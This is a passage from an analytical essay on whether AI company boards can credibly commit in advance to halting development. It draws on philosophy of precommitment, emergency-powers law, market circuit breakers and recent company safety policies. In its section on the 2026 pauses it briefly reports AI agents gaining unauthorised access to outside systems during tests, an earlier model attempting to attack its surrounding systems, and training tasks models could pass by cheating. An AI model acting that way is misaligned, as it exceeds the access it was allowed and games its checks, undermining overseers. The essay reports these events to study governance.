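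M measures how many times worse a missed alarm is than a needless halt. If a needless halt only costs money, M can be enormous. But a needless halt can also raise the risk of extinction, for instance by handing the lead to a careless rival. If each needless halt does a fifth as much harm as a missed alarm, M is 5 and the strict rule is better, however many lives are at stake. A defender of strict rules who accepts that the stakes are extreme therefore needs to show that drastic action often backfires, not just that it is expensive.

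### Keeping a commitment that no longer pays

So far the directors have kept to whatever policy they chose. But a rule is worth adopting only if they will still follow it when breaking it looks better, and a strict maximiser of expected value seems to have no reason to follow it then.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is the standard test case. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and the money will be in your account hours before you would drink it. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking it will gain you nothing. Because you know this tonight, you can't form the intention, so you don't get the money.

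Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a case from David Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I would gain nothing by helping you. You know this, so we each harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that I have misunderstood what reason requires. I cannot sincerely assure you of my help while planning to withhold it, and you can tell whether I am sincere. My best course is therefore to give the assurance and keep it, and my reason for helping you is that helping is part of that course. Edward McClennen defends a similar view, called resolute choice. Both philosophers hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her aims, even when it requires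 an act that, taken alone, does not serve them. McClennen (1993) says in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that, on the standard theory, people can treat a rule only as a maxim, and so must settle for second best.

Critics accept that forming the intention is beneficial but deny that this makes the later act rational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that the rationality of forming an intention does not transfer to the act. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, looks for a middle way between those two approaches, which he calls wise choice. Philosophers broadly agree that people should stick to sensible plans when tempted, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin.

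Gauthier's own theory has a limit. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarises it, people should not act on an intention if doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never formed it. If you helped with my harvest, helping with yours passes this test, because I still end up better off than if I had harvested alone. Nuclear retaliation fails it badly. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a nation that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack came. The threat may be worth making even though the nation should never carry it out.

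Suppose a company gets $30 billion in government contracts by promising to halt if a danger sign appears. If halting costs $10 billion, the company is still better off than if it had never promised, so on Gauthier's view it should keep its word. If the company is worth $500 billion and halting would destroy it, it would be worse off than if it had never promised, so his view doesn't require it to halt. The government should have foreseen this. The larger the sacrifice a promise might require, the less anyone can rely on a rational company to keep it.

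When directors count 10¹⁶ future lives in their decisions, everyone can foresee that some estimate will one day outweigh any promise they make, whether it favours a halt or a launch. The directors may be sincere, but unless they are also resolute, nobody has much reason to trust their assurances. They would have to give someone else the power to hold them to their word, as Ulysses did.

### Who is tying whom?

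Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses fits politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he says that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses, besides binding himself to the mast, also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

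Company charters often fit Seip's remark, since founders write them and later directors and investors are bound by them. Anthropic's ownership structure, for example, restrains ordinary stockholders much more than it restrains the founders. It is therefore weak evidence that the founders distrust their own judgement, though the arrangement may still be a good one, because stockholders may need restraining.

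Jeremy Waldron made the best-known case against constitutional precommitment in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). Kis (2009) sets out two of his main objections in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. The first is that Ulysses is one man who is lucid now and will be deranged later, while a community contains people who disagree in good faith at both times, so nobody can say that the majority that wrote the constitution was lucid and that today's majority is deranged. The second is that judges, unlike Ulysses's crew, don't have exact instructions to follow. They have to interpret abstract principles, and so end up using their own judgement instead of carrying out the community's.

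Waldron accepts that communities sometimes panic. But he says that panics pass, and that a procedure that delays the decision is enough to deal with them without taking the decision away from the majority.

Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), defends binding constitutions against the worry that they let the dead rule the living. He argues that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so fixed procedures help later generations govern themselves. Waldron replies that settling a procedure is different from ruling out particular decisions. Kis answers that even when everyone involved is rational, some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and that this can justify committing to those procedures. Rothwell, in *Ulysses Rebound*, thinks both sides wrongly assume that a real commitment has to be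 self-imposed.

Waldron's objection is weaker in one way when applied to a board. Most of the people the board's decisions could harm never voted for it, so a rule that restrains directors takes no power from the public. His points about disagreement and interpretation still apply. New directors may reasonably ask why their predecessors' estimate of the risk should count for more than theirs. And if a company promises to halt when a model becomes "dangerous", whoever decides what counts as dangerous largely controls whether it halts.

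### Rules with an exit

A strict rule does the most harm in the rare case that its drafters did not foresee. Many institutions therefore add an escape clause, which releases a party from its commitment in stated circumstances. In the earlier example, suppose an escape clause lets the directors catch one more real alarm than the strict rule does, but causes 3 more needless halts. They now miss 3 real alarms and halt needlessly 6 times, for a total loss of 3M + 6. This is better than both the strict rule and discretion when M is between 3 and 14. When M is above 14, discretion is still better than the rule, even with the escape clause.

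Central banking offers a model of a commitment that is both credible and flexible. A government that can't convince the public that it will keep inflation low can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, while keeping the right to dismiss the banker if it accepts the political damage. The prospect of that damage protects the banker in normal times. In an extreme crisis the government would accept it, and the banker, knowing this, adopts the policy the government wants before being dismissed. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* explains how a commitment can have both properties in terms of audience costs, the damage politicians suffer when people who are watching see them break their word.

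The penalty for using an escape clause has to be set at the right level. If it is too low, nobody believes the commitment, and expectations can cause the very crisis the clause was meant for. For example, if currency traders think a government will use its escape clause to devalue, they sell the currency, and the government may then have to devalue. A penalty also does little to restrain someone who believes the stakes are astronomical. A director who thinks a halt is worth $130 quadrillion will pay a $1 billion penalty for breaking the rule. Requiring her to persuade other people is more likely to stop her than raising the penalty.

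In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) designs emergency powers on this principle. After a terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. It would then need a majority vote to continue for two or three months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for two more, and 80% after that. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees supervising the emergency, and the government would have to show them every document. As the threshold rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency, so a government that wants to keep its powers has reason to use them mildly.

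Ackerman took inspiration from the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so he had strong reason to resist unless the danger was real, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. About ninety dictators served over three hundred years, and none overstayed. Ackerman doesn't recommend the Roman office today, since modern countries would be foolish to replace an experienced leader during a crisis.

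Other legal scholars were not persuaded by Ackerman's proposal. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, call it brave, but also the most ambitious of many "elaborate superstructures" that commentators have devised in trying to do the impossible. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Politicians who exploit panic do seem unlikely to vote for a system that stops them. The best time to adopt such limits is probably before anyone knows who will hold power in the next emergency.

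On a board of seven, Ackerman's thresholds would require four votes to start a halt, then five and eventually six to renew it, so that two directors could end it. Rising thresholds suit a threat that fades. Ackerman assumes terrorism is such a threat because he thinks it does not endanger the survival of Western democracies, and he worries more about emergency powers that never lapse. But if a model is as dangerous after eight months as it was on the first day, a rising threshold could end the halt while the danger remains. To avoid that, a board could instead keep the halt in place until five of the seven directors vote to lift it.

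Stock exchanges bind themselves with a simpler rule. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall steeply. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in one day and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies near the end of the session. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified, and the short halts end automatically. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

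A short automatic pause reduces the loss from false alarms. If a pause causes a tenth of the loss of a full halt, the 40 false alarms under the commitment to halt cause a loss of 4 instead of 40, and the total loss falls to M + 4. This is lower than the total under discretion for any value of M, and lower than the total under the strict rule unless a missed alarm is less serious than a false one. The calculation assumes that the board can tell real alarms from false ones during the pause, which is far from certain for a danger that nobody has seen before. A longer halt could still require a vote, so the company would be bound both to pause briefly and not to extend the pause without a vote.

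Automatic triggers can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced stock-market circuit breakers, triggered by moves of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Many observers thought the thresholds made the falls worse, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. At a company with an automatic pause, the people who want to launch may avoid running the test that would trigger it.

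## Have AI companies kept their advance commitments to stop?

It is hard to find a case where an AI company's commitment to stop came due and the company broke it. Most of these commitments were too vague to test, or the company rewrote them before they came due.

The oldest of these commitments is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

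As written, the clause would require more of OpenAI than a pause, because OpenAI would be giving up the race to a rival. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. The clause also applies only if the rival is ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors. An OpenAI director could conclude that this triggered the clause, or answer that OpenAI was just as close. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a late-stage race with no time for safety precautions, but in a close race nobody is clearly ahead, so the clause may never apply.

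The promise still seems to be in force, though OpenAI rarely mentions it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Not For Private Gain reports that the agreements with the attorneys general require the business to adopt the Charter, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that it stands by the clause and explain how it would carry it out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists five principles for the company, none of which includes a promise to assist a rival. He does predict periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, but OpenAI could do that without giving up anything.

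### Anthropic's promise to pause

An if-then commitment should avoid this vagueness by naming the condition and the response in advance. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on such commitments in September 2023. When a model reached a specified capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get the next set of safeguards ready in time.

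Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a bad actor was racing towards an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

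Anthropic met its commitment the first time it was seriously tested, and it did not have to pause. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

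The record also has some flaws, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its history of the policy. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, and some of the tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. These two changes were not large, but they made the rules easier to meet.

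### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company, led the work.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
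| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no promise of such a case |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months |

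Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on its procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises a serious effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

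Under its current policy, Anthropic may proceed partly on the grounds that a new model adds little to dangers that other companies have already created. If it does, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is a real check on the decision to go ahead, but the old policy had a presumption in favour of stopping.

On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then its threshold for automating research. It added that ruling this ability out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that applies only when AI can fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. An outsider could suspect Anthropic of changing the threshold because its models were about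 to reach it. The old threshold may also have been a poor one, since the company's own testers found it hard to tell whether the model had reached it.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

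### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the world could end up less safe if it stopped alone. The company would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether the conditions in its commitments had been met. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

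The "then" part of the commitment was also a problem, because Anthropic had left the safeguards beyond ASL-3 largely undefined and came to think it might not be able to achieve them alone. It cites the RAND research institute, which considers its own highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible" to meet and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by this stage, but says US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

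Finally, a company that faces heavy consequences whenever it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it, just as it has a reason to avoid a test that would trigger an automatic pause. Version 3.0 removes much of that incentive, because Anthropic can now report a high risk without having to stop. However, Williams and Freund doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk and launching anyway would alarm people as much as a pause would.

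### Was it a promise?

Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he said he had never seen it that way. He had discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing, and he expected a completely new kind of risk policy to change drastically as people learned from it. He thought its purpose was to build agreement on rules that governments would then impose on everyone. Once regulation looked unlikely, he thought the policy was better used to increase openness than to promise to stop unilaterally.

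Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told people that the policy did bind the company, and that some people had made career decisions because of it. They also argued that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment, and that Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest in the answer.

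Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which by its own account would mean falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They prefer an honest change to either, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

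Williams and Freund's verdict depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next. Companies that copied the original policy may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also think it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. These promises would burden the company fairly little, so competition does not explain their absence.

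Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is, in effect, that stopping alone may raise rather than lower the risk of catastrophe. This is itself an expected-value judgement, and it may be correct. But a company in a race can usually find reasons to reach that judgement, and a promise doesn't constrain a company that can drop it whenever its latest estimate of the consequences favours doing so.

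Anthropic at least made the change openly, and before the policy required a pause. It would say that it had learned something since 2023, while its critics would say that it had begun to give in to the temptation the commitment was meant to guard against. The policy gave no one outside the company the power to decide who was right.

### How a race changes the calculation

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to measure how far competition pushes companies beyond the pace they would choose together. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster usually raises the risk because it leaves less time to accumulate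 safety knowledge. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals' businesses, but keeps the full benefit of arriving early. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if

reduction in hazard from the extra month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

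where hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, r of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the extra month has to reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, nobody could gain on anyone else, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

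| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Taking away the reward for speed first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or about 91%. If the labs instead start by counting the danger their own research creates for everyone, taking away the reward afterwards accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. The average of the two orders is 65%.

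Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them himself, and he treats 75% as the top of a range. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average is 44%. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to match, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that assumption. When the full-speed probability is below about 12%, no strength of contest matches the assumption. The results therefore don't apply for anyone who accepts an estimate like the superforecasters' 0.38%.

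Gan finds that one lab slowing down alone, which is the important case for Anthropic's argument, reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one lab adopted the common-rule pace and its two rivals did not react, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61% under his formula. Starting from 25%, the same step could lower it to about 17% at best. In his main scenario, the rivals respond to a large slowdown by slowing somewhat themselves, which would reduce the risk a little more.

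A fall of 14 percentage points is much smaller than what a common rule achieves, but far larger than the one in a million that justified the six-month delay. Directors who accepted the model and counted the lives of everyone on Earth would slow down even if other labs did not. In the model, labs race because they consider only their own businesses.

Gan's model assumes that all three labs are equally careful, so it leaves out the effect Anthropic fears most. When a safety-minded lab drops back, its rivals might become more dangerous, perhaps because they lose access to its research or no longer feel pressure to match its safeguards. In the 75% scenario, the hazard from each rival would have to rise by nearly half before the slowdown stopped helping. An increase that large is possible, but it is a lot to assume, and Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of it.

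### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

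OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to a tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The same post quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned of extinction from AI and thinks the statement plays down the danger. He says that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, somebody would close it at once.

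The statement fits Gan's analysis well, since it calls for a common rule and gives a reason why a lone company will not act. It is also convenient for a company to endorse, because it requires nothing of the company until governments agree. Yet OpenAI had already paused some of its training when the statement appeared, and Anthropic soon paused some as well.

### The pauses of 2026

That summer the two companies disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Its *Pacing our model development* states that this was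 "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an earlier freeze, in April, on all changes to the company's main training tasks, which lasted about a month. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing most new features.

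The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force did not require Anthropic to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company still said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. So a company can slow down without having promised to, even during a race. This counts against the strongest claims about competitive pressure and supports Karnofsky's view that dropping the promise did not rule out pausing.

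The pauses are weaker evidence about what a company would do if stopping would seriously hurt its business. They were short and partial, and came after failures that embarrassed both companies. Unreliable agents are also bad for business, so each company had commercial reasons to fix them. In Gan's model, a lab that falls half a month behind two level rivals has a 32.5% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33.3% if all three are level. If it falls six months behind, its chance drops to 24%. Since the two leading companies slowed at around the same time, each probably lost even less ground to the other.

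Each company also decided for itself when to resume. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", which makes the promise only as firm as the company's judgement at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

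OpenAI did adopt one firm rule for stopping individual runs. Its new monitoring system pages staff when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so stopping is the default when nobody is sure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The rule doesn't govern the company's overall pace, which its leaders still decide.

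### A trigger that went off

One of the slowdowns followed from a written commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, calls for stopping development of a model that reaches "Critical" capability until the company has adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were ready, as its framework required.

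OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. OpenAI paused many training runs and tests without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, and it accepted a delay to an important product. It allowed other runs and tests to continue if they met the new security requirements. A complete stop would also have stopped the safety tests.

However, the framework did not say which safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had planned to specify them before any model reached that level, but had not. It therefore had to set the standard and judge whether Astra met it within a few weeks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The safeguards may well be good. When OpenAI tested the models without its usual protections,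 an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But if a company can set the standard after seeing the model, the commitment ensures only that the model is judged against some standard.

Not For Private Gain also draws attention to the narrower Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. California can penalize OpenAI for violating this framework. The commitment to stop developing a Critical model, which was the promise that mattered most in August, is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework.

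### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also had an escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, but Anthropic could act on a rival's expected progress, before any release. Under both clauses, the company starts from a high standard and may lower it. For future safeguards, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy instead starts from a lower standard, and the company adopts stronger safeguards if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

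A clause like OpenAI's keeps caution as the default and requires the company to point to something a rival has actually done. But when several companies have such clauses, one careless release can free all of them to lower their safeguards, and each company that does so gives the others another reason to follow. The developer with the weakest protections would then set the standard for everyone, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards pushes standards up, but it applies only where matching costs about the same, so it is weakest for the most expensive measures.

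Companies could escape this problem by accepting a rule that binds them all. In September 2026, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe in the 75% scenario would fall to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by shifting more of their remaining computing power to capability research.

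## When is unusual action justified?

Companies have mostly kept the right to rewrite their promises, so the board at the time usually decides whether to take a drastic step. Writers on regulation, auditing and AI safety have proposed tests that could guide those directors. Most had other decisions in mind, such as whether to launch a product, but their tests also apply to a halt. The six-month delay shows what each test would require.

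The estimate of how much difference the action would make has to be credible. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest breaking a risk into separate events and giving each to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. For the delay, one group could estimate how dangerous the product is, another how much of that danger six months of safety work would remove, and a third how rivals would respond. The method is meant to guard against companies that want a low estimate, but it works equally well against a director who wants a high one.

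The directors also need the authority to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to state who has the power to stop a product, not just to recommend stopping it. The board would have to confirm that the decision belongs to it and record a reason that its duties allow.

Milder steps should come first. Rosenbacke and colleagues use bank supervision as their model. A bank supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning, then an order, and rarely needs the strongest powers. Suppose a three-month delay would achieve 98% of the risk reduction of a six-month delay at half the cost. The extra three months would then cost $5 billion and save an expected 160 lives, worth about $2 billion, so the board should choose the shorter delay.

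Irreversible steps need more support than reversible ones. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for irreversible ones, though for a hypothetical US government project, not a company. A delay is only partly reversible, because the board can end it early but can't recover the weeks already lost.

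Someone who did not produce the estimate should check it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, calls for a permanent team that examines how a company manages risk and reports to the board. In the case of the delay, that team could ask how the advisers arrived at one in a million.

The board also needs a plan for how others will respond, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse would have her project plan ahead for crises such as a rival's breakthrough or the theft of a model. A company's directors would need to know what they will do if a competitor launches in the third week of a delay or half the researchers resign, and what evidence would make them end the delay.

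### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk an organisation will accept. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

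Many industries use two limits like these. When a risk falls between them, a company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is stricter than ordinary expected-value reasoning. If the board took "grossly" to mean ten times, it would have to delay the product even if the delay reduced extinction risk by only about one in 100 million, a benefit worth $1 billion. The ordinary break-even point was one in 10 million.

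Regulators seldom derive their risk limits from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Some look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Most seem to have copied other regulators, and many have the same limit for an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the annual probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

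A limit on individual risk doesn't depend on how many people share the risk, and the six-month delay shows why that matters. If the advisers are right, launching on time adds one in a million to everyone's chance of dying. Treated as an annual risk, that is at the edge of what the UK nuclear regulator considers broadly acceptable for an individual. But Switzerland's environment office considers a one-in-a-billion annual chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable at fixed installations and in tunnels. The chance of disaster from the launch would be a thousand times higher, and the disaster could kill 8 billion people.

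### A fixed limit or a fresh calculation?

Suppose the board forbids any launch that adds more than one in a billion to the risk of extinction. It must then delay a product that adds one in 100 million. The delay would cost $10 billion and save only 80 expected lives, worth about $1 billion, so launching has the higher expected value. Now suppose another product adds one in 2 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would remove that risk. The limit does not require the safeguard, but adding it has the higher expected value because it would save four expected lives, worth $52 million.

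If the estimates were accurate and the directors unbiased, a fresh calculation would be better than a fixed limit in both cases. But directors choose a fixed limit before they know which answer will suit them, which Koessler and colleagues think helps to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A limit also links the estimate to a decision, so a company can't commission an alarming report and then ignore it. A single limit on expected deaths can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the company can see where another dollar of safety spending would do the most good.

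A fixed limit on estimated risk gives people a reason to manipulate the estimate. If the limit is one in a billion, a team whose estimate comes out at 1.1 in a billion will look for assumptions that bring it down to 0.9. The uncertainty makes this easy, and expressing the result as a number gives it what Koessler and colleagues call an "added veneer of plausibility". Even honest estimates are poor, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

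It is also unclear what baseline to measure the added risk against. If the baseline includes the dangers a company expects its competitors to create anyway, the company's own product may seem to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without settling them. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating the harm it will do. Risk estimates would help set those thresholds. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company could also be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission more outside tests. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates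 became more reliable.

This seems right for a board that has been told "one in a million". That estimate is ten times the break-even point, so the directors should meet and investigate. But it is too unreliable to settle their vote, because the advisers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or about the direction of the effect.

### The value of checking first

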